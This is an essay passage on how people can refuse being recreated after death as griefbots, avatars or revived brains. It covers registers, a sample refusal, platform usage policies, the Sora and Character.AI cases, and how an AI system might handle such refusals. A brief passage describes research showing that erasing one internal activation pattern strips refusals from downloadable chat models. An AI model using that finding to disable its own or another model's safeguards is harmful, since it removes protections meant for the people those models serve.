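In most of the United States, these settings override a will. If Ruth named her son as the recipient of her Google data in 2019 and wrote her refusal in 2028, he would still get the data under the older setting. She should check her settings on the day she signs the refusal.

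The companies control what the settings offer. Bartholomew points out that the American model law does not require them to offer permanent deletion, and that they can change their terms for dead users very quickly. The National Law Review (2026) also describes terms that let a platform keep years of private messages and photos for up to six months after a family deletes an account.

Bödecker and Karla (2025), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Personal Data in Ghostbots Post-Mortem*, propose a single "digital will" that would send instructions to every platform. Ruth would give each person a role with its own permissions. Her executor could open everything until the job was done, while a friend might see only a few photographs. She would also decide whether anyone could make a ghostbot, from which data, who could talk to it and for how long. Once someone had confirmed her death, the system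 would send her instructions automatically. They checked the design for logical consistency and against imagined scenarios, but did not test it with real platforms.

Such a system would need confirmation that Ruth was dead. Harbinja and colleagues note that platforms have no international system for recognising death certificates electronically. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for proving identity online, now has a group working on death. It contributed to *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026), so at least some of the people who could fix this problem are studying it.

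### A public register

Harbinja and colleagues also suggest a searchable register of refusals. A company would have to consult it before making a griefbot, and could face civil or even criminal penalties for ignoring a refusal. The register would avoid the problem of death certificates, because the company would only need to know whether the person refused.

In *From bones to bytes* (2025), Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues propose a "data donor card" backed by a national register, modelled on the organ donation system. Registered decisions would be legally binding, and companies would check the register before using a person's data. The card is mainly for people who want to donate, but the register could also record refusals, as Britain's organ register already does.

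A register of refusals would be harder to make work than an organ register, which only hospitals need to check. A closer comparison is the American Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003 and lists more than 240 million phone numbers. Telemarketers must remove those numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days. Honest firms comply, but swindlers still call. A register of refusals would probably affect the griefbot trade in much the same way. It would still be useful, because regulators can find established companies and their bank accounts.

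The check would have to cover general chatbot platforms as well as griefbot companies. In 2024 an American father discovered a chatbot that used the name and photograph of his daughter, Jennifer Crecente, who was murdered in 2006. Someone had made it on Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to, and the company removed it after a public outcry. A check when the user typed her name might have prevented it if she had been on a register, but she died before such chatbots existed.

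A register would not have affected the bot that Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, the researcher who hopes to predict patients' wishes, built of his dead father more than a decade ago. He built it so that his future children could know their grandfather, and kept it on a laptop that only the family could use. After they had started talking to it, he realised that he had never asked his father's permission. He told Belanger that he thinks his father would have been fine with it, but he regrets not asking. A conversation while his father was alive would have settled the matter. The lawyer in National Magazine, who wants a national register, also advises people to tell those they love "aloud and in writing".

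### Identifying people in order to protect them

A register has to store something that identifies Ruth. Her name alone would match many other people. Her name, date of birth and place of birth would usually be enough when a customer orders a griefbot by filling in a form. But detecting an avatar made from an unlabelled photograph would require a record of her face.

Even very accurate face matching makes mistakes when the list is long. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, a search through ten million faces will return ten wrong people on average. A central collection of faces and voices would also give anyone who stole it the material to imitate people who especially wanted to avoid imitation.

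Scrambling the entries would give only limited protection. The register could replace each name and birth date with a hash, a string of characters that is easy to calculate from them but hard to reverse. An attacker who knows Ruth's name could still calculate the hash for every possible birth date and look for a match in the register. There are only about 40,000 dates in 110 years, so this would take a laptop less than a second.

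A better design would add a secret key to the calculation, so that only the register's staff could produce the strings. Companies would send a name and birth details, receive only a yes or no, and face a limit on how many people they could ask about. The register should probably leave out faces, even though it will then miss some avatars.

The register would also need money and staff for as long as anyone might want to bring back the people on it. France's long wait for the register provided for in its 2016 law shows that passing a law is not enough. If the entries carried digital signatures, staff would have to re-sign them with newer methods before advances in computing made the old signatures easy to forge. Keeping copies in several national archives would make the record more likely to survive a change of government.

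### Notices for machines and searches for faces

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. Many operators of these programs comply, but the file cannot stop a program that ignores it. *BotCentral Card* (2026), a draft technical specification, would let the owner of a web address state separately whether programs may retrieve its pages, train on them or act on the site. The owner would prove control of the address by placing a code in its technical records or on the site, and a shared registry would store the owner's choices.

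A similar card for people could give separate answers on griefbots, avatars and revival, and software could read it quickly. Proof of control would become a problem after death, because Ruth keeps her web address only while someone pays the annual fee. If her family stopped paying, a stranger could buy the address and publish the opposite answers.

Likeness-matching services search for imitations that already exist. In 2025 YouTube began offering many of its creators a tool that finds videos in which AI may have copied their face. The creator supplies identity papers and a short video of themselves, reviews the matches and asks for removal. For a dead person, someone else would have to review the matches, year after year. The search covers only published videos and can't find a private avatar, so it suits Robin Williams far better than Ruth.

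### Where to send an objection

Even if Ruth's friend has the signed refusal and knows which company runs the griefbot, she still needs someone there to accept it. Shi and DiFranzo examined what 93 services told the public about objections or redress, and found that for 82 of them the information was missing, ambiguous or too general for an outsider to work out the process. Fifty-two of the 93 services had a general reporting process, 12 gave only an email address and 18 offered no visible route.

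Seventy-seven services gave little information about deletion or export. Fifty-three described a way to request deletion and 16 a way to delete an account, while 15 were unclear and 9 showed no way at all. Only 15 clearly offered export. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that services also explain what happens to backups, public copies and material the program has generated. They found that 53 services relied on the uploader's assertion about the person represented, and 12 more were unclear about how they checked. So at many services, Ruth's son would face no visible check beyond his own word.

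These figures describe public pages, mostly in English. Shi and DiFranzo did not open accounts or send in test objections, so some companies may have good internal controls, though these would be of little use to Ruth's friend, who has no account and can't see them. One person did most of the classifying. The 93 also included 17 services for dead pets and 23 general tools, but the result was no better among the 53 for dead humans, 49 of which gave little information on objections.

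### What a company can still delete

If the company agrees to delete the griefbot, what staff need to erase depends on how it works. If it runs on a prompt and a searchable store of messages, they can erase both. If it is a fine-tuned model, they can erase the file of adjusted weights. Either way, they should also erase the cloned voice and any conversations that would let a user rebuild the griefbot.

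If a company trained a general language model on Ruth's public posts, there is no separate piece of the model to remove, because training on a text slightly changes a very large number of weights, which billions of other texts have also changed. Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025), in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*, argue that this undermines the right to erasure in European law. The company could train the whole model again without her posts, at enormous cost. It could train the model further to suppress what it learned, though the information may resurface. It could also filter the model's replies, though a later update might break the filter.

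This matters less for Ruth than it may seem, because a schoolteacher's few hundred posts among trillions of words would hardly teach a model to imitate her, unless the user supplied more of her writing. But a model may be able to imitate a novelist or prolific blogger when given only their name. Deleting the originals after training would not prevent this, so their refusal would work only if the model declined such requests.

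### When the executor dies

A refusal that needs a particular person to defend it will seldom last fifty years. An executor's work usually ends within a year or two, and executors are often the same age as the person who chose them. English law lets an executor's own executor take over unfinished duties, but this chain ends if someone in it dies without a will.

*“Virtually” Still Immortal* (2025), advice from the Canadian law firm Hull & Hull, contains a useful idea for making a refusal last, although its sample wording is for people who want a chatbot. A "Digital Legacy Guardian" would oversee the bot. The bot would switch off after five years unless the guardian approved it again, so it would stop if the guardian died or lost interest.

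A refusal should also stay in force without anyone having to act. Ruth's should have no expiry date and need no renewal, so that it remains valid after her chosen defender dies. She will still need someone who can complain if a company breaks it. An organisation would be a better final backup than a person because it can replace its staff, although it can also close or change its policy.

### A model refusal

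Few places would enforce every line of the version below, and a lawyer should adapt it to local law. It covers data, likeness and living again separately, so that someone who has signed up for cryonics but objects to avatars can leave out the third clause.

> I, Ruth Miller, born in York on 4 May 1951, make this refusal freely, and it has no end date. My family and friends may keep and read what I sent them, but nobody may use my messages, writings, recordings or records to make a program that speaks as me. People may show real photographs and recordings of me, but nobody may use my name, face or voice to make me seem to say or do anything new, in public or in private, even with a label. I do not want to live or be conscious again by any means, even if the new life would be happy and even if this refusal puts my life at risk. Nobody may store my body, head or brain for revival, or scan my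 brain to make a working model of it. I give my organs for transplantation only, and I refuse to make any other anatomical gift of my body or any part of it. I refuse because one life is enough for me and I want people to remember me as I was. If someone invents a method I have not named, use this reason to decide whether I would have refused it. Joan Park may enforce this refusal, then anyone she appoints in writing, then the organisation named in my will. Nobody may consent in my place, and only I can change this refusal, in writing. If someone ignores it, delete any program that imitates me, but if there is good reason to think the program is conscious, do not destroy it on my account. If I am alive again, ask me. I sign and date this before two adult witnesses who are not my relatives and inherit nothing from me.

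The opening gives her birth details so that nobody confuses her with another Ruth Miller. The first clause lets her children keep her letters but forbids one use of them. Many accounts have no setting for that distinction, so she must still choose whether to delete each account or give someone access to it.

The second clause would have allowed the screens at Timberlake's Super Bowl show but not a synthetic duet. It mentions labels because a disclaimer was once enough under New York's law. Because the clause covers Ruth's name, it also applies to a text chatbot that her granddaughter makes from memory, where Ruth's claim on others is weakest. If she doesn't mind private imitations like this, she should say so in the clause.

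Ruth needs an explicit third clause because "Do not bring me back" might be taken to mean only a chatbot. The words about risk to life, which "Do not freeze me" lacked, are there in case the law one day treats stored bodies as patients. The last sentence uses the language of the American law on body donation, including the word "only", which keeps her brain out of research. Someone who doesn't want to donate organs would leave out everything after "any part".

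The fourth clause gives a reason for the refusal, which will guide future readers better than a list of technologies would. Ruth should replace that reason with her own. If she fears only pain or loneliness, she should write that, knowing that a later reader might then think a painless revival among friends is acceptable.

The fifth clause is meant to stop heirs from authorising what she refused, though a court might not enforce it against them where the law gives them the right to consent. It also rules out treating a program's prediction that she would have changed her mind as her consent. Requiring a written statement has the same drawback as the rules on body donation, since it could exclude a real change of mind at the end of her life.

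The sixth clause prevents anyone from using Ruth's refusal to justify killing a conscious being, and leaves the final decision to her if she really has returned. She should give signed copies of the document to Joan, her children and her doctor, and tell them what it contains. If she signs it again every few years, and after any serious diagnosis, nobody will have to guess whether a refusal she made at thirty was still her wish at eighty-five.

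## What an AI system should do when it meets a refusal

An AI system may be the first to find a refusal. For example, a widow may upload her husband's messages to a chatbot and ask it to answer as him, forgetting that he told her in one of them never to do this. If the model finds that message, its response will depend on how the developer trained it and on the developer's rules for users.

### What developers forbid

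Those rules mostly target deception. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to deceive people by impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" without disclosing it. Super Brain's avatar, which an elderly woman mistook for her dead son, would break a rule like that. But the rule would allow a griefbot of someone who had refused one, as long as the user knew what it was.

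OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, don't mention the dead in their usage rules. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November bans using someone's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". It doesn't say who could consent for a dead person, and a widow who knows she is typing to an imitation of her husband isn't confused. OpenAI also bans compiling people's private information without their authorisation. That comes closer to covering a griefbot made from someone's letters, if the rule protects the dead at all. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids impersonation that misleads people about where something came from, but allows "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", so a griefbot that discloses what it is might be allowed as fiction.

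Character.AI has a stricter rule for the characters its users make. They may not use anyone's name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts", according to *Impersonation Prohibition*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. This would cover even an honest griefbot, but the rule doesn't define the permissible contexts or who can give permission for someone who has died. Character.AI also reserves the right to keep a shared character running after its maker deletes their account, according to ConductAtlas, so a user who regrets making one may be unable to withdraw it.

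Meta doesn't let a Facebook user's legacy contact read the dead person's messages. For its downloadable Llama models, Meta forbids impersonating anyone without "consent, authorization, or legal right". Under that wording, an heir could claim a legal right to have the dead person impersonated even if that person had refused.

None of these rules covers a refusal, and enforcing them for a dead person can be awkward. Google has a form for complaints about the use of a person's likeness in its AI image and video tools. To submit it, the person shown must take a selfie and pass a check that they are alive, and the instructions give no alternative for relatives.

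### Martin Luther King on Sora

OpenAI had to improvise a rule about depicting the dead in October 2025, soon after it launched Sora, an app that made realistic videos from written descriptions. Living users could record themselves and decide who else might use their likeness, but the app also allowed videos of dead public figures, who could not make that choice. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes how, within three weeks, people had made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. The daughter of the comedian George Carlin was getting daily emails about videos of her father and called it "overwhelming, and depressing", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

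OpenAI paused videos of King after his estate complained. CP24 (2025) reports that the company cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control, and that estates could ask it to block a likeness. King's daughter Bernice found the free speech argument less convincing, and called many of the videos "foolishness" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025).

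This rule let the estate opt out. It worked for King because his estate is famous and well funded. PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes* quotes the objection that many of the dead have no such estate. The rule also gave no separate weight to what the dead person had wanted, so a family that liked the videos could have let them stay up.

OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end of developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes the decision to the cost of computing and a shift towards business customers. The promise to estates seems to have lapsed with the product, since OpenAI's current usage policies contain nothing like it.

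### Jennifer Crecente on Character.AI

In October 2024, Drew Crecente learned from a Google Alert that someone had made a chatbot of his murdered daughter. It used her yearbook photo and presented her as a video game journalist, like Drew's brother Brian. People had already started at least 69 chats with it. Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024) describes how Drew used Character.AI's support form to ask the company to remove the bot, keep the records of who had made it and prevent anyone from making another. He got an automatic reply with a case number. Then Brian complained to his almost 31,000 followers on X, and an hour and a half later the company announced there that the bot was gone.

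Character.AI called the bot impersonation. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, told Business Insider that it wasn't quite that, because anyone could see it was an AI. If he is right, a rule that banned only deception would not have required its removal. Futurism's *Ghast in the Machine* quotes Brian Crecente asking why it was "up to the grieving and the aggrieved" to report such things.

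Five months later, lawyers for Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, also found several bots on the app with his name and face. Nolan (2025) reports in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* that one offered calls in an imitation of his voice. The company removed these bots too, and said it was constantly adding to a blocklist meant to stop users from creating such characters. A blocklist is the right kind of tool because it works before anyone is hurt, and a company could easily add refusals to it. But this one hadn't stopped users from creating bots of Sewell, whose death had been in the news since October.

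The rule's wording has given relatives little protection since then. It was the same in October 2026 as in May, according to ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Community Guidelines*, and still doesn't mention the dead.

### What a model can know

During a conversation, a model can use the user's words, any files the user uploads, and any search tools or databases the developer has connected. These are often enough to confirm that a celebrity is dead, but usually not that a schoolteacher with a common name is. A man the user calls "my late husband" may be alive and have left her, which would make imitating him a different and nastier act. Even if he is dead, the model can't tell whether she is his widow.

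In *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) tested whether two chatbots would impersonate a dead user. They typed an invented person's details into six accounts. A day later, they told the chatbots that the account belonged to a friend who had died and asked them to pretend to be the friend. ChatGPT declined, but Replika, a companion app, agreed and also gave out personal and financial details. Neither chatbot had a reliable way to check that anyone had died.

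ChatGPT's answer in such a very small test shouldn't reassure anyone much. In a study by Manning and colleagues, GPT-4 readily played volunteers' dead relatives. A user can also leave out the name and the death and ask for "a retired welder from Hull who hates fuss and calls me petal", a request that a novelist might word in exactly the same way.

Some users may ask for an invented character when they really want a dead person who refused to be recreated, but a filter for these requests would mostly flag novelists. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for an invented character is of this kind, and that the filter spots 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 correctly and 1,998 by mistake, so about one flag in 23 would be right. It makes more sense for a model to act on what it learns openly. When someone asks it to speak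 as a real person who has died, it can ask once whether that person left any wishes about being recreated, and look for a refusal in the files it already has permission to read.

A refusal in an uploaded file raises a technical problem. Developers train models not to obey instructions in such files, because attackers hide instructions there. OpenAI has published a "chain of command" for its models, in which instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, but not from a dead husband whose letters a user uploads. The model should still treat "never make a bot of me" in an old letter as a fact about what he wanted, though not as a command. Similarly, if a letter mentioned a guest's nut allergy, a model planning the dinner should take it into account even if nobody told it to.

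### Models that anyone can download

All this applies only while the developer controls the model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it privately. The company can't see these users' requests, check them against a blocklist or recall the copies. Users can also train the model not to refuse. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 downloadable chat models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity, and that erasing it made the models comply with most requests they would otherwise have refused.

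A private griefbot doesn't need the newest model. One man used a 2024 model to build an imitation of himself that confused some of his friends.

A determined user will get round a company's checks, but most of the people Li and Lan interviewed had used ordinary chatbots, and few mourners will learn to alter a model's weights. A company that runs a downloaded model as a public service can also add its own checks, and a regulator can require them.

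### A widow with her husband's messages

Suppose a widow shows a commercial assistant ten years of messages from her husband, including one that reads: "Please don't ever turn me into one of those bots." She asks the assistant to speak as him for an evening.

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to make a griefbot from the private messages of a dead man who had clearly said he never wanted to be reconstructed. Someone who thinks refusals are binding would want the assistant to decline, because his wish was clear and she would be giving his private messages to a company. Those who think only the living have claims might excuse a griefbot made secretly at home, but they have more reason to object to an assistant that makes one for anybody who asks. The argument that revival could rescue someone doesn't apply, since a griefbot wouldn't bring him back.

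The widow's best argument is that survivors share the decision, because she wrote half of the messages and the loss is hers. Her husband's refusal makes that argument fairly weak. Spitale and Germani read Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska as accepting the next of kin's permission where the dead person never gave explicit consent. That is sensible when someone left no instructions, but here the widow would be giving herself permission to do what he had asked her not to.

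The assistant should therefore decline. A reasonable objection is that if it declines only because she mentioned the message, she will learn to leave it out next time. Some people will do that, and the assistant can't stop them. Others mention a refusal because it troubles them, and they may want to talk about it more than they want the imitation. If she says he later changed his mind, the assistant may as well believe her, since she could have got the imitation by never mentioning the refusal. The exception is a refusal that says only he could change it, and only in writing.

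The assistant can still find what he wrote about the children and quote it with the dates, or help her write him a letter. Direct quotation is safer than describing him in the third person, since volunteers in Manning and colleagues' study were soon calling the narrator "grandma". If he objected to a machine reading his messages, even a search would go against his wishes, and she would have to read them herself. The assistant should explain in a sentence or two why it won't play him, without lecturing her on consent.

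### A studio with an actor's recordings

Suppose an actor wrote that nobody was to generate new performances by her. A studio that owns hours of recordings of her asks a video system to generate a new scene with her in it, and her son, who inherited her rights, has signed the consent form.

The studio can't claim to be bereaved. On the first view, her refusal settles the matter. On the second, working actors need to know that such refusals hold, and audiences have an interest in not being fooled. On the third, her son can speak about his own memories of her, but he can't supply the consent she withheld. On the fourth, the scene would rescue nobody. All four views therefore oppose the scene, at least at first. Someone who accepts Bartholomew's twenty-year term would allow it once the term ends. An unfinished film is a harder case because the crew's wages may depend on completing it, but the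 studio can usually rewrite the part or hire a double.

Yet a studio may get an exemption more easily than most, because Google says it may make exceptions to its rules for documentary or artistic reasons. *A Right to Be Left Dead* mentions a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain that used a synthetic copy of his voice without telling audiences. Its director said that Bourdain had written the words, which makes this a milder case than an invented scene, but Bourdain had never spoken them.

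Unlike a chatbot in the middle of a conversation, a company that sells video generation to studios has time to ask for documents. It could require written consent from the actor or, if she left no instructions, from her heirs. Heirs should be able to add a refusal but never to cancel the actor's own. OpenAI's rule for Sora let the family do both.

### A preserved brain and a note

The hardest request for an AI system to handle may never arise. Suppose that in 2150 a cryonics company uses an AI system far more capable than any person. The company has a woman's preserved brain, which the system can repair. It also has a note in her handwriting that reads "Never bring me back", and nobody who knew her is alive.

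The views give different answers in this case. If her refusal is binding, the system should not revive her. If only the living have claims, the note is evidence of how she would feel on waking, and she would have no complaint if she were happy. Reviving her might still make people alive in 2150 who have written similar notes feel less safe. The sharing view has almost nothing to apply to, because her great-great-grandchildren may be curious about her but share no memories with her. A supporter of rescue has the strongest reason to wake her, particularly if she wrote the note in fear of a disease that doctors can now cure.

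They all require knowing why she wrote the refusal. None gives any weight to the company's wish to show that its product works, or requires anyone to hurry.

### Who should decide

A system's prediction of a person's feelings is not her decision, even if the system could read everything she left and predict those feelings better than any relative. It would also be dangerous for every clinic to run a copy of the same system, because one flaw in its values could lead the copies to wake thousands of people who had refused, all within a week.

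Developers don't give their present systems this sort of authority. OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes medical or legal actions without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations, and someone able to stop any machine that acts on a human body. It waives the review for a few decisions "wholly favorable to the individual", such as paying an insurance claim. Revival isn't among them, and it can't be assumed to qualify, because people disagree about whether it would benefit someone who had refused it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, gives first priority to not undermining human oversight.

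These rules suit systems that may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. By 2150 the system might understand brains so much better than its reviewers do that their approval could become a formality. It would still need permission to revive someone, just as a surgeon needs permission to operate on a patient who knows much less than he does. The person who left a note refusing revival isn't there to give that permission, so someone with public authority has to decide whether the note still stands.

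An AI system can reasonably decline, on its own judgement, to revive a person who refused revival, because declining leaves the matter open for people to settle. It shouldn't revive her on its own judgement, or destroy her brain to make sure nobody else does.

The company that runs the system has a conflict of interest in deciding whether to overrule the note. It would profit greatly from the first successful revival, and it may also want to stop paying for storage in liquid nitrogen. Like the system, it should be free to veto a revival but not to authorise one that the person has refused.

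The remaining option is a court. Judges are slow and may know little about the science, and a company could move the brain to a country where judges are more likely to side with it. But a court has to hear the other side and give its reasons in public, and it can appoint somebody to argue for a person who can't speak. English judges did this for Anthony Bland, whom the Hillsborough disaster had left permanently unconscious, before they allowed his doctors to stop feeding him in 1993. The woman in storage would need an advocate like that, because everyone else involved might favour reviving her so that they could meet her.

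### The case for waiting

A court could take years to decide this, because the brain will stay preserved. Nobody can undo waking her, but if the court waits and turns out to be wrong, it can still have her woken later.

Waiting is not entirely neutral, though, because she stays asleep only if everyone who ever has charge of her decides not to wake her. If there is a 2 per cent chance in any decade that whoever is in charge decides to wake her, the chance that somebody does so is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, over 300 years, and about 87 per cent over 1,000.

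Storage may also be what she refused. "Never bring me back" doesn't clearly forbid it, and a woman who signed up for cryonics and later wrote those words may not have minded where her body was. But if she wrote that nobody was to store her, or that she wanted burial in accordance with her faith, storing her until the dispute is settled would violate her wishes the whole time and give those who oppose them most of what they want.

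It would help if the court set a time limit of, say, five years to establish that the note is genuine and to look for her reasons. Nobody could scan or warm the brain during that time. If the note proves genuine and nothing suggests that she meant something narrower, the company should bury her. Hospitals already let Jehovah's Witnesses die when they clearly refuse blood, and most doctors accept that they must. The same reasoning supports burying her, even if, as supporters of rescue will say, this kills a patient whom doctors could have saved.

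Waiting is much easier with records, because the widow can keep her husband's messages for the rest of her life without going against anything he wrote. The company has no such reason to keep its copy, which hackers could steal or the company could sell along with the business. It should therefore delete the upload once the assistant has declined the request.
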